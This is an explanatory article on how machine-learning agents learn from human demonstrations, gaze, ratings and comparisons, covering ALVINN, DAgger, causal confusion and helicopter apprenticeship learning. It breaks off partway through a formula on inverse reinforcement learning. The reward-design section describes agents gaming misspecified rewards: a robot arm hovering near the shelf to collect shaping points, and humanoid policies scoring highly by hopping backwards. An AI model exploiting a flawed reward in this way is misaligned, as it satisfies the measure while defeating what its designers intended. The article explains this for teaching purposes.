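# How machine learning agents learn from human demonstrations, gaze and ratings

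## What it means for a person to teach a learning agent

A learning agent is a program or robot that observes a situation, chooses an action, and improves its choices with experience. Some agents learn by trial and error alone, but many learn at least partly from people, who can show an agent what to do, direct its attention to what matters, or judge what it has done. Engineers have used such teaching to steer cars, fly model helicopters, train robot arms and shape the answers that chat assistants give. The methods developed in separate areas of robotics and machine learning and still have separate names (imitation learning, learning from demonstration, reinforcement learning from human feedback), but they share a small vocabulary and, to a large extent, one mathematical model of the teacher.

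### Policy, reward and return

A robot arm in a kitchen has to put a mug on a shelf. Ten times a second, it receives an observation, which consists of a camera image and its joint angles. It responds with an action, a small movement of the joints or the gripper. The robot's policy is the rule that determines how it responds to each observation. A policy can choose a single action ("if the gripper is around the handle, close it") or assign probabilities to several, say 90% to closing the gripper and 10% to moving slightly left. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the numbers inside it.

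A reward is a number that scores a state or an action. The robot's return is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot gets 10 points only at the moment the mug stands on the shelf. The return is about 3.7 if this takes ten seconds, or 100 steps, and about 1.3 if it takes twenty seconds. Discounting therefore favors the faster policy, although nobody wrote a rule about speed. An action that earns no points itself, such as opening the cabinet door, can also be worth taking because it leads to points later.

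Supervised learning starts from examples that already contain the right answer. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), an MIT doctoral thesis, describes a knowledgeable supervisor who picks hundreds or thousands of examples, from which the program learns a mapping from input to output. For the kitchen robot, an example would be one observation together with the movement to make. In reinforcement learning, the robot has no such examples. It tries movements and receives rewards, which indicate how well it did but not what it should have done. From these rewards it gradually estimates how much return each action leads to from each state. It has to divide its time between the action that looks best so far and others that might turn out better.

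### Why a reward is hard to write

Somebody has to supply the reward. The obvious one, 10 points for putting a mug on the shelf, is hard to learn from because an untrained robot arm moves more or less at random. It may go days without lifting the mug, and as long as every attempt earns zero, the robot can't learn which movements are better.

So the designer adds hints, such as 0.1 points for every step in which the gripper holds the mug close to the shelf. Suppose an attempt lasts up to 300 steps and ends when the mug is in place. Ignoring the discount, a robot that hovers beside the shelf until time runs out collects 30 points, while one that promptly places the mug collects little more than 10, so a good reinforcement learner will hover. The designer notices, changes the weights, trains again, and checks for other unintended behavior.

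*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the same problem in general terms: a reward may be easy to optimise but poorly matched to what the designer wants, or well matched but too sparse to learn from. Finding a reward that avoids both problems mostly takes trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts from the researchers behind eight publications on self-driving of how they had arrived at their rewards. In all eight cases, they had tuned the rewards by hand until the car drove acceptably. Practitioners struggle even in Hungry-Thirsty, a small simulated test world. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used a version of it in a study with 11 practitioners to test a measure meant to help people choose between reward functions.

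Language models now do some of this work. In Eureka, a language model writes several candidate rewards as program code, a separate policy trains on each, and the model revises the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View* shows one round of this on a simulated button-pressing task. All eight candidates ran without errors, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%. Rewards written this way typically beat human-written ones by a wide margin, according to the paper.

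An agent can score highly while behaving in ways nobody asked for. In the same paper's tests on a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the reward was at fault, the researchers scripted policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. On another task, in which a robot scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The raters were two of the paper's own authors, which limits the evidence, but hopping backwards is clearly unnatural.

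A kitchen also has rules that no manufacturer could know in advance. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) gives the example of a household where the red-handled knife must stay out of the dishwasher because it rusts. The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs* gives another example, how much dressing to put on a salad. Teaching is useful in practice because owners know these things and can recognise when a robot gets them right, but few could write them down as a formula.

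### Showing, looking and judging

The idea that machines might learn from people roughly as people learn from each other took shape at the MIT Media Lab in the 2000s. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal called it socially guided machine learning, and the lab's *Socially Guided Machine Learning* page lists papers from 2004 to 2008. Thomaz drew on studies of how adults teach children: they point things out, put the right object within reach and adjust the difficulty, while the child's expression shows them what the child has understood. Some researchers had already let people reward a learning program, assuming that a person's reward works like a programmed one. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested that assumption. *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* (Thomaz and Cakmak) reports that a robot called Leonardo, exploring a puzzle box on its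 own, needed 11.2 actions on average to reach one of the experiment's goals, against 3.56 with a human teacher (there were nine teachers), although it learned a larger set of skills on its own. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys five kinds of guidance beyond the ordinary demonstration: feedback on single actions, preferences between behaviours, high-level goals, attention, and demonstrations that leave out the actions, as a video does. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) expands that survey. Both surveys weigh the information each kind of guidance gives the learner against the effort it requires from the teacher.

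To demonstrate the mug task, the owner moves the robot's arm by hand or by remote control to put the mug on the shelf while the robot records. Fifteen seconds of this yields 150 pairs of observation and action. That is a lot of information, because each pair includes the exact movement a competent person made at that moment. The robot can copy those movements by supervised learning, which researchers call behavioural cloning, or it can try to work out what reward the owner was pursuing.

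Giving a demonstration takes skill, time and often equipment, since a remote-control rig is expensive and not everybody can operate one. For some tasks, no person can give a good demonstration. If a robot's owner carries a mug around a kettle, the recording doesn't show whether she avoided the kettle because it was hot or because she happened to be standing on that side. It also contains no data on what to do if the mug slips, because it never slipped while she was carrying it. How much a demonstration reveals also depends partly on the demonstrator's intentions. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2016) in which people behaved differently when they meant to teach than when they were simply doing the task, which made the goal easier to see. Imitation algorithms learned substantially more from the demonstrations meant to teach.

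A teacher's gaze can show which parts of a scene matter to the task. Human eyes see sharply only in a small central region, so people have to look at whatever they need to know about next. If a teacher placing a mug looks at a gap between two bowls just before the arm moves, the gap matters and is probably where the mug is going, and the agent can ignore the wallpaper. Infants use adults' gaze in a similar way as they develop what psychologists call joint attention. Recording gaze adds almost no work for the teacher, because an eye tracker can run while she demonstrates. It requires hardware and calibration, although software can now estimate gaze less precisely from an ordinary webcam. However, a glance at the mug does not specify whether to grip it by the handle or the rim, or how hard, and people also look at things for reasons unrelated to the task.

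To give ratings, the owner watches the arm and presses one key for "good" when the gripper closes neatly on the handle and another for "bad" when it knocks over a bowl. She needs only a mouse and keyboard, and she doesn't have to be able to operate the arm herself, much as a coach can improve an athlete who is far better at the sport. But she does have to pay close attention, because she must keep watching an agent that performs badly at first.

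A "bad" rating rules out one movement but doesn't show which of the many others would have been right. It also doesn't identify which action the owner meant. If she presses the key half a second late, the robot has already taken five more actions. Working out which action a rating refers to is called the credit assignment problem.

### Rating one action, comparing two behaviours

The owner can also give her judgement through comparisons. A rating applies to one action at one moment, whereas for a comparison she watches two short recordings of the robot and picks the one she prefers.

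Suppose a cabinet door is open and the robot arm has to swing away from the shelf to get round it. The owner may well rate that movement "bad" because it looks like a mistake at the time, but in a recording of the whole manoeuvre she can clearly see that it is right. Comparing recordings also spares her from keeping a consistent rating scale, because she never has to decide whether today's clumsy success deserves the same mark as yesterday's.

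Each comparison takes longer than a key press because the person has to watch two recordings, but a learner can manage with few comparisons. Both surveys cite work by Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which people gave feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. Engineers can get more use out of the answers by training a network, called a reward model, to predict them. But an answer of "the left one" doesn't show how much better the left recording was, or which second of it made the difference. It may also be unclear what the owner was judging by. If one recording shows a quick arm and the other a gentle arm, her choice depends on whether she is thinking about saving time or protecting her dishes.

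### How a choice becomes evidence about a reward

To learn from choices like these, the robot needs some assumption about how a person's choices relate to what the person wants. The usual assumption is noisily rational choice: people tend to pick the better option, and slip more often when the options are close. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person picks option c as

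P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the options c′ the person could have picked, including c. Beta (β) sets how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 the rewards make no difference and the choice is random. As β grows, the best option wins almost every time.

If the rewards of two recordings differ by 1 and β = 1, the owner picks the better one with probability e / (e + 1), or about 73%. At β = 3, the probability would be 95%. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding 5 points to both recordings doesn't change the probability. Doubling all the rewards while halving β doesn't change it either, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a teacher is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

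The robot then applies the formula in reverse to infer the owner's preferences from her choices. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that a gentle placement is worth 1 point more than a quick one or that it is worth 1 point less. The owner picks the gentle recording. With β = 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 73%. A second gentle choice raises it to 88%. If she then picks the quick one, perhaps because the phone rang, it falls back to 73%. Such a slip is harmless because the formula allows for noise. If the robot had assumed that she always chooses perfectly, a single wrong click would have permanently ruled out the true hypothesis.

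Jeon and colleagues show that the formula covers much more than comparisons, as long as we specify the options the person chose from. In a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have taken. When the person rates the robot with a key press, "good" chooses what the robot did and "bad" chooses what the person had expected it to do. Switching the robot off is also a choice, because the person could have let it continue. Their table of feedback types does not include gaze, for which the options are less obvious.

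They illustrate the difference between a comparison and a demonstration with a simulated robot that has to get past a rug. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, and both paths end at the goal, the choice rules out every reward under which crossing the rug is good, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more, because the person could also have chosen paths that never reach the goal.

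That extra information depends on the robot having the right set of options, so Jeon and colleagues warn that leaving the set implicit is risky. If the remote control could not move the arm to the left of the kettle, a robot that counts that route among the owner's options will conclude that she disliked it, even though she could not have chosen it. The model also treats her errors as random, but they can be systematic. If the camera angle hides how hard the gripper is squeezing, she may prefer the rougher recording every time, and each further comparison will make the robot more confident of the wrong reward.

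## Learning to drive by copying a driver

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began training neural networks to steer a converted Chevy van. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), eventually learned to follow a road from about five minutes of a person's driving. It is an early example of behavioural cloning. Pomerleau had to deal with two problems that still affect the method. A good driver never demonstrates how to recover from mistakes, and a network can learn to predict the driver's actions from the wrong part of its input.

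### ALVINN

In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version of the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads instead of a human driver's steering. Each picture was paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network then steered the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. A conventional program had recently driven the same course twice as fast, but its developers had spent many months designing and tuning it, while the network had trained for half an hour.

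A set of simulated road pictures took about six hours to compute, and a network trained on gentle curves drove poorly when the real road bent sharply. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore switched to training on a human driver's steering. While a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour, the computer paired each camera image with the person's steering direction at that moment.

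The network was tiny by current standards. Its input was the camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels. Each of the 960 pixels fed all five hidden units, and each hidden unit fed all 30 output units, which makes 4,950 connections. Each output unit stood for one steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right.

The training target was a "hill" of activity centred on the driver's steering direction. Each output unit had a target of exp(−d²/10), where d is the unit's distance from that direction. If the direction lay halfway between two units, both had a target of 0.98, the next unit on either side 0.80, and the one after that 0.54. This made learning easier because nearly identical images required nearly identical outputs. With a single active unit as the target, a slight shift of the road could have required one unit to switch off and its neighbour to switch on. The computer steered towards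 the centre of the hill, so the van could also turn in directions between two units.

The driver kept the van in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no images from near the edge and no examples of steering back. The network was bound to drift off-centre at some point and would need such examples to recover, so Pomerleau had the computer make them. It shifted each image sideways in steps of 0.25 metres, seven to the left and seven to the right, moving the nearby road at the bottom of the picture further than the distant road at the top. This made the van appear up to 1.75 metres from its real position. The computer also adjusted the steering direction to match, so one image of driving straight ahead produced several examples of steering back to the centre from either side.

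Long straight stretches caused trouble too, because hundreds of similar images could make the network lose what it had learned about bends. The computer therefore trained the network on a changing set of 200 images. Each new camera image and its 14 shifted copies replaced the ten old images that the network predicted best and five others chosen at random. The random choice was needed because the driver occasionally steered the wrong way for a moment. The network could not learn to predict these mistakes, so if the computer had replaced only the best-predicted images, the mistakes would have slowly filled the set.

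After about 50 rounds, or five minutes, the network could drive on parts of the road it had not trained on, in varied weather and at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove for up to half a mile, until they reached the end of the road or a difficult intersection. The hidden units learned to respond to the painted lines on the highway and to the edges of the road on single-lane roads, although nobody had programmed them to do so. *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1993) reports speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

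### The behavioural cloning loss

In general, behavioural cloning looks for the policy π that minimises

L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

where oᵢ is the i-th of N recorded observations, aᵢ is what the demonstrator did, and ℓ is a penalty for predicting something else. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the penalty is often the squared difference. If the driver turned the wheel by 5 degrees and the policy predicts 3, the penalty is 4. For discrete actions, such as moves in a board game, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's choice. A policy that gave that choice 90% pays about 0.1, and one that gave it 10% pays about 2.3.

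The squared penalty works badly when there are two good actions. If a driver passes a fallen branch on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the prediction with the lowest average penalty is to drive straight into it. ALVINN had a related problem, even though its output units could represent two directions at once. At a fork, the first version could produce a hill of activation for each road, and the steering then swung back and forth between them. Many current robot arms use diffusion policies, which can choose one of several good actions without averaging them.

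### How small mistakes grow

The loss only measures mistakes in situations that the driver got into. Once the policy is steering, its own actions determine what the camera records next. One mistake can therefore lead to another, which is called compounding error. For example, a slightly late turn brings the van nearer the edge, where the policy has had little or no training, so it is more likely to make another mistake that takes the van further still.

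Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad a cloned policy's mistakes can get. Suppose a trip lasts T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 whenever the van is off the road. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the cloned policy would act differently from the expert in the situations the expert meets. We can then bound the total penalty from the policy's mistakes with a three-part argument.

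1. Let the expert drive while a computer notes what the policy would have done. On average, the two disagree on Tε of the T steps, so the probability that they disagree at least once is at most Tε.
2. If they never disagree, the policy would have made the same trip, at no extra cost.
3. If they disagree at least once, assume the worst, which is an extra cost of 1 on every step, or T in total.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T. With J for the expected total cost of a trip and π* for the expert's policy,

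J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If a policy has a 1% chance of error per step, the bound for a 100-step trip is 100 steps off the road, which is uninformative because that is the whole trip. But we can calculate the two extremes directly. If the van never gets back on the road after its first mistake, the probability that it is off the road after t steps is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over the 100 steps gives an average of about 37 steps off the road. If the van recovers at once, the average is 1 step.

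The gap widens on longer trips. Over 200 steps, the van that never recovers spends about 114 steps off the road, three times as many as over 100 steps, while the van that recovers at once spends 2. The bound becomes more useful when mistakes are rare. At an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, the van that never recovers averages 4.9 steps off the road, and the bound is 10.

Errors also grow quadratically outside driving. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output as the input for the next prediction. If the program makes 1% errors when its inputs are correct, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100 when it uses its own outputs as inputs.

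### DAgger

More demonstrations of good driving do little about this, because they mostly repeat the same situations. ALVINN's shifted images help, but they depend on simple geometry. A computer can estimate what a road looks like from a metre further left, but predicting what a kitchen looks like after a robot arm has knocked over a pan would be much harder.

*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tennis coach who first shows the stroke, then watches the student try it and corrects the angle or the speed. A demonstration or some instructions are usually enough to teach someone to open a door, but a tennis coach can't explain every possible mistake in advance, so it is more practical to wait and correct the ones the student makes.

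Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and the computer records the situations it gets into.
3. For each of these situations, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken.
4. The computer adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
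5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the computer keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

If the van drifts towards the verge in the second round, the data for the third round includes images from the verge, each labelled with the steering the expert would use to return to the road. In an optional variant, the van carries out the expert's action instead of the policy's on a randomly chosen share of the steps, and this share shrinks each round. This keeps very bad early policies from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never lead to.

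The guarantee for DAgger rests on a different way of counting mistakes. Let ε now be the probability of disagreeing with the expert in situations that the policy itself gets into, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. Compare a trip on which the policy drives for 40 steps before the expert takes over with one on which it drives for 41. The two differ in one action, so the expected difference in cost is at most u times the probability of a disagreement at step 41. Going from a trip driven entirely by the expert to one driven entirely by the policy takes T such changes, so

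J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

If the expert can always get the van back on course immediately, u is 1, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds 1 extra step of error, as in the example above. If a wrong turn sends the van over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. So DAgger's advantage depends on whether an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes.

We still need to show that DAgger finds a policy with a small ε of this kind. Each new policy meets situations that may differ from those in its training data, and whatever it gets wrong goes into the data for the next one. Under suitable conditions, training on all the data so far is a "no-regret" method, which means that, averaged over many rounds, the policies do almost as well as the best single policy chosen afterwards with all the data. If they do well on average, at least one does well in the situations it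 creates for itself. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uT rounds, one policy in the sequence does worse than the expert by at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error of that best single policy.

The proof requires a bounded, strongly convex loss, which roughly means a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network does not have that shape. The guarantee is also of little use if no available policy can match the expert in all the situations that come up, because ε_N is then large.

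Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct joystick position for game images, and a linear policy learned to predict it. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of training data, because the expert's laps were very similar. With one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. An earlier method, SMILe, which mixes the policies from all rounds at random, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

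In Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the training data did not show what to do right in front of an obstacle. The policies trained with DAgger got stuck there in earlier rounds and learned to get free. They covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

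The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help read the next letter. Plain supervised training got 83.6% of the letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. The program's earlier guesses affect only a small part of its input, since most of the input is the image of the next letter.

### Experts who only take over when they have to

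*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) describes why DAgger is difficult for a human expert teaching a rally car. The expert has to label every situation the learner visits, including many that neither she nor a good learner would ever get into. If she labels them live, she has to turn a steering wheel that does not control the car. She can't feel the effect of her steering, so she reacts late and then overcorrects. If she labels recordings afterwards, the work is tedious, and the untrained policy has already been driving a real car.

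One way to reduce the expert's work is to call on her only when the learner's uncertainty is high. But she must then supply single actions at unpredictable moments, and control may switch between person and machine from one step to the next, which can make the car unstable. In Human-Gated DAgger, the expert watches the policy drive, takes over when she thinks it necessary, and returns control afterwards. The algorithm trains the policy on the parts of the trip that she drove.

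Spencer and colleagues also use the parts of the drive when the human was not steering. If she lets the car continue, its driving is probably good enough, and if she takes over, the situation just before was probably bad. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, trains an estimate of how well things will go after each possible action. The estimate should be on the "good enough" side of a threshold while she leaves the car alone and on the other side when she takes over. The car can then learn to stay near the middle of the track, and it can learn from her steering how to return from the edge.

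In tests on a simulated and a real driving task, the learner learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving. That minute excludes the time the expert spent watching the learner drive, so the method reduces the strain on the expert but doesn't remove it. The method also needs a car and a track where someone can safely wait to see whether the learner will recover.

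The labour matters less if the expert is a program, as in the Mario experiment. Developers of language models now use a similar method called on-policy distillation. A small model writes an answer, a larger model computes the probability it would have given each word, and the small model is trained to bring its own probabilities closer to those. Like the learner in DAgger, the small model is corrected on its own attempts, including what it writes after a mistake.

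### Whether plain cloning is as bad as the bound

The quadratic bound describes a worst case and takes ε as given. In practice, ε depends on the amount of data, and longer demonstrations contain more data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that a longer task need not make cloning any worse if the policy is trained with the logarithmic penalty, a result cited in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025).

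As a rough calculation, suppose that one policy handles every step and that its error rate per step, ε, is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. Then n demonstrations of T steps each provide nT examples, so ε = c/(nT) for some constant c. The probability that the policy ever departs from the expert's behaviour during a trip of T steps is at most Tε = c/n. This bound does not depend on T, because doubling the length of the trips doubles both the opportunities for a mistake and the number of examples in each demonstration.

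This reasoning holds only if the policy can reproduce the expert's behaviour. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, point out that robots often can't, because their sensors and bodies differ from a person's. A learner that can't reproduce the expert's behaviour has to make some mistakes, and they argue that it needs to interact with its environment because a fixed set of demonstrations is not enough.

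The optimistic result also relies on the policy often choosing the same action as the expert. That is reasonable for chess moves or words, but a policy will almost never match the driver's steering angle exactly. If we count every difference as a mistake, ε is close to 1 even for an excellent copy.

Simchowitz and colleagues therefore studied what happens when errors are small but never zero. They proved that cloning can fail even in stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance fades quickly by itself. For some of these systems, any policy that reacts smoothly and deterministically to the current state, however it learned from the demonstrations, makes errors that exceed those on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

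The trouble comes from how the policy reacts to its own errors. Suppose a van's distance from its proper path shrinks by 10% per step, while the policy adds an error of 1 millimetre per step. The distance then levels off at 1 centimetre. If the policy instead reacts slightly wrongly to being off the path, so that the distance grows by 10% per step, the same 1-millimetre errors grow to about 138 metres after 100 steps. If the expert always stays on the path, the demonstrations may not show which reaction is right.

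The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose reactions keep that system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, since both settle on their own, but it would not match the demonstrations. Any other policy would make one of the two systems unstable.

In a simulation of one such system, a policy trained with the squared penalty strayed further and further from the expert's path. Random control inputs caused larger errors at first, but these did not grow, and in the end the random inputs did better than all the learned policies. A low error on the demonstrations can therefore be misleading even in a stable system with a perfectly consistent expert. The researchers built this system to be difficult, so we can't infer from the result how often real robots run into the problem.

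Diffusion policies did better in the same simulation, and better still when they committed to several actions at a time (action chunking). Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in errors if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path. ALVINN's shifted images served a similar purpose, since they gave the network examples from both sides of the centre line. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from fixed demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

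### Copying the wrong cue

Behavioural cloning can also fail because the policy relies on something that merely accompanies the driver's decisions. The first ALVINN network had an input unit that indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and an output unit that indicated the same for the current image. This rarely changes between images, so the network could have got the output right almost every time by copying the input, without using the camera image. Pomerleau prevented this by giving the input unit random values early in training. Once the network had learned to judge the brightness from the image, he supplied the true values, which helped it to steer.

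De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this kind of failure causal confusion in 2019 and illustrated it with a brake light. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the camera records the dashboard along with the road. A policy trained on these recordings can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in front of the car. When this policy drives, the light comes on only once the car is braking, so the car doesn't start to brake.

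Suppose the recording lasts an hour, at ten images per second, and the driver brakes 20 times for 3 seconds each. If the light lags by one image, a policy that copies the light is wrong on the first image of each braking and the first image after it ends. That makes 40 errors in 36,000 images, or about 0.1%. A second policy brakes for pedestrians but starts and stops braking half a second too early or too late, so it makes 200 errors, or about 0.6%. The first policy therefore has the lower cloning loss, even though it will never brake when it drives the car.

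Extra information can make a cloned policy worse. If the camera records the dashboard, the policy can learn to brake when the brake indicator light is on, although the light only comes on because the driver is braking. If the dashboard is out of view, the policy has to learn from the road. De Haan and colleagues tested this effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. An action is usually similar to the one before it, so the policies could predict the expert well by repeating the previous action, but they scored lower when they performed the tasks themselves than policies trained without it.

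More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the light and the braking occur together in those too. For the same reason, testing the policy on recordings it hasn't trained on doesn't reveal the problem, which shows up when the policy drives.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues proposed first training one network that can work with any selection of its inputs, for example with the pedestrian but without the light, or the other way round. The learner then looks for the right selection by running the policy with different selections and comparing the rewards, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the selections lead to different actions. This requires some interaction, but far less than learning the task from scratch. The method also requires splitting the observation into separate factors, which is much easier in a simple game than in a street scene. With 20 factors,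 there are about a million possible selections.

DAgger can correct the same mistake without identifying the cue. When the light is off and the car approaches a pedestrian, the expert says to brake, and after enough of these examples the light no longer predicts braking so well. Another option is to record the driver's gaze, since she would often have been looking at the pedestrian. Neither method can supply a cue that is missing from the policy's input. If the driver braked because she heard a siren and the car has no microphone, the policy can at best learn to drive sensibly without that information.

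## Learning what a helicopter pilot is trying to do

A machine can try to work out what a demonstrator wants to achieve and then find its own way of achieving it, instead of copying the demonstrator's actions. Between 2006 and 2010, Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng used this approach to teach Stanford University's model helicopters aerobatics. Their expert pilot eventually agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

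### One intended flight from several imperfect ones

The helicopters were radio-controlled competition models, about 1.4 metres long and weighing about 5 kilograms. A computer on the ground received their sensor readings and sent commands through an ordinary hobby transmitter. The commands could tilt the helicopter forwards or sideways, turn its nose, and change the main rotor's thrust.

To fly a stunt, a computer needs to know the path the helicopter should take. An engineer could write the path by hand, but a helicopter must be physically able to fly it. The team repeatedly failed to write such a path for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter hangs with its tail towards the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. A pilot's demonstration is flyable but never perfect. The pilot may drift sideways during a flip, or fly one loop wider than the next.

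Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, treated each demonstration as a flawed recording of the same intended flight. Simply averaging the recordings doesn't work. If the helicopter is upside down after one second in one recording and still on its side in another, the average mixes two different stages of the flip, and the resulting path may be impossible to fly. The researchers instead assumed that

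recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + drift + random error

The state includes the helicopter's position, orientation, speed and controls. The states the pilot intended must follow each other in a way that roughly agrees with a model of the helicopter's physics. The pilot also gave some advice, such as that a good flip stays in one place and a loop lies in a vertical plane. The algorithm treated this advice as further evidence and allowed for some error, since no helicopter can flip exactly on the spot.

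At the start, the computer knows neither the intended flight nor which moments match, so it alternates between two calculations:

1. It takes the current matching as correct and estimates the flight that best fits the recordings, the physics and the advice.
2. It takes that flight as correct and stretches or compresses each recording in time to fit it.

The loops in the estimated flight were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although nobody had programmed in a rule that loops should be round.

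The computer also needed to predict how the helicopter would respond to its commands. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) started with a crude model based on 20 minutes of flight. During some stunts, its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to 3 g, three times the acceleration of gravity. They attributed these errors mainly to factors the model left out, such as the air the rotor had set in motion.

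The matched recordings removed the need to model the air, which would have been difficult. The computer fitted a separate model for each moment of the stunt and gave the most weight to data from within a second or two of that moment. This works if the air behaves similarly each time the helicopter reaches the same stage.

The reward penalised the helicopter for straying from the intended flight. Many different weightings of the penalties worked, probably because the helicopter could fly almost exactly along the estimated path. Twenty times a second, the computer replanned the next two seconds of flight from the helicopter's current position.

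### How the computer compared with the pilot

The pilot demonstrated each stunt about ten times, and the team used the best five or so demonstrations. The helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt. During rolls on the spot, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the team's earlier controller, which followed a hand-written path. On its first full airshow, a rapid sequence of stunts, the helicopter had a root-mean-square position error of 3.29 metres. The team then added data from the helicopter's own flights to the physics model, which reduced the error to 1.75 metres.

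Abbeel and colleagues report that the computer usually followed the intended path more consistently than the pilot. That comparison somewhat favours the computer, which was trying to follow that exact path, while the pilot had never seen it. The pilot's verdict is better evidence, although it is only one person's opinion. The engine-off landings are easier to judge. In this emergency manoeuvre, the helicopter keeps its rotor spinning as it falls and uses the stored energy to slow down just above the ground. The computer landed this way 25 times without damaging the helicopter.

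A reward for following a path works in an empty sky, but it would be useless on a motorway, where the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason to learn a more general reward that reflects how much the driver cares about avoiding collisions, staying in the right lane, and so on.

### Working backwards from actions to a reward

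Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose that the expert behaves optimally and that the reward depends only on the state. Then, for every state s and every alternative action a,

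Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where a* is the expert's action, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and V(s′) is the expected return from there if the expert continues. In other words, no other action can lead to a better future than the expert's.

A reward of zero everywhere also meets this condition, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which departing from the expert's choices would earn much less, and among these, small and simple ones. This rules out the zero reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the expert's.

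Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the expert without having to identify the right reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

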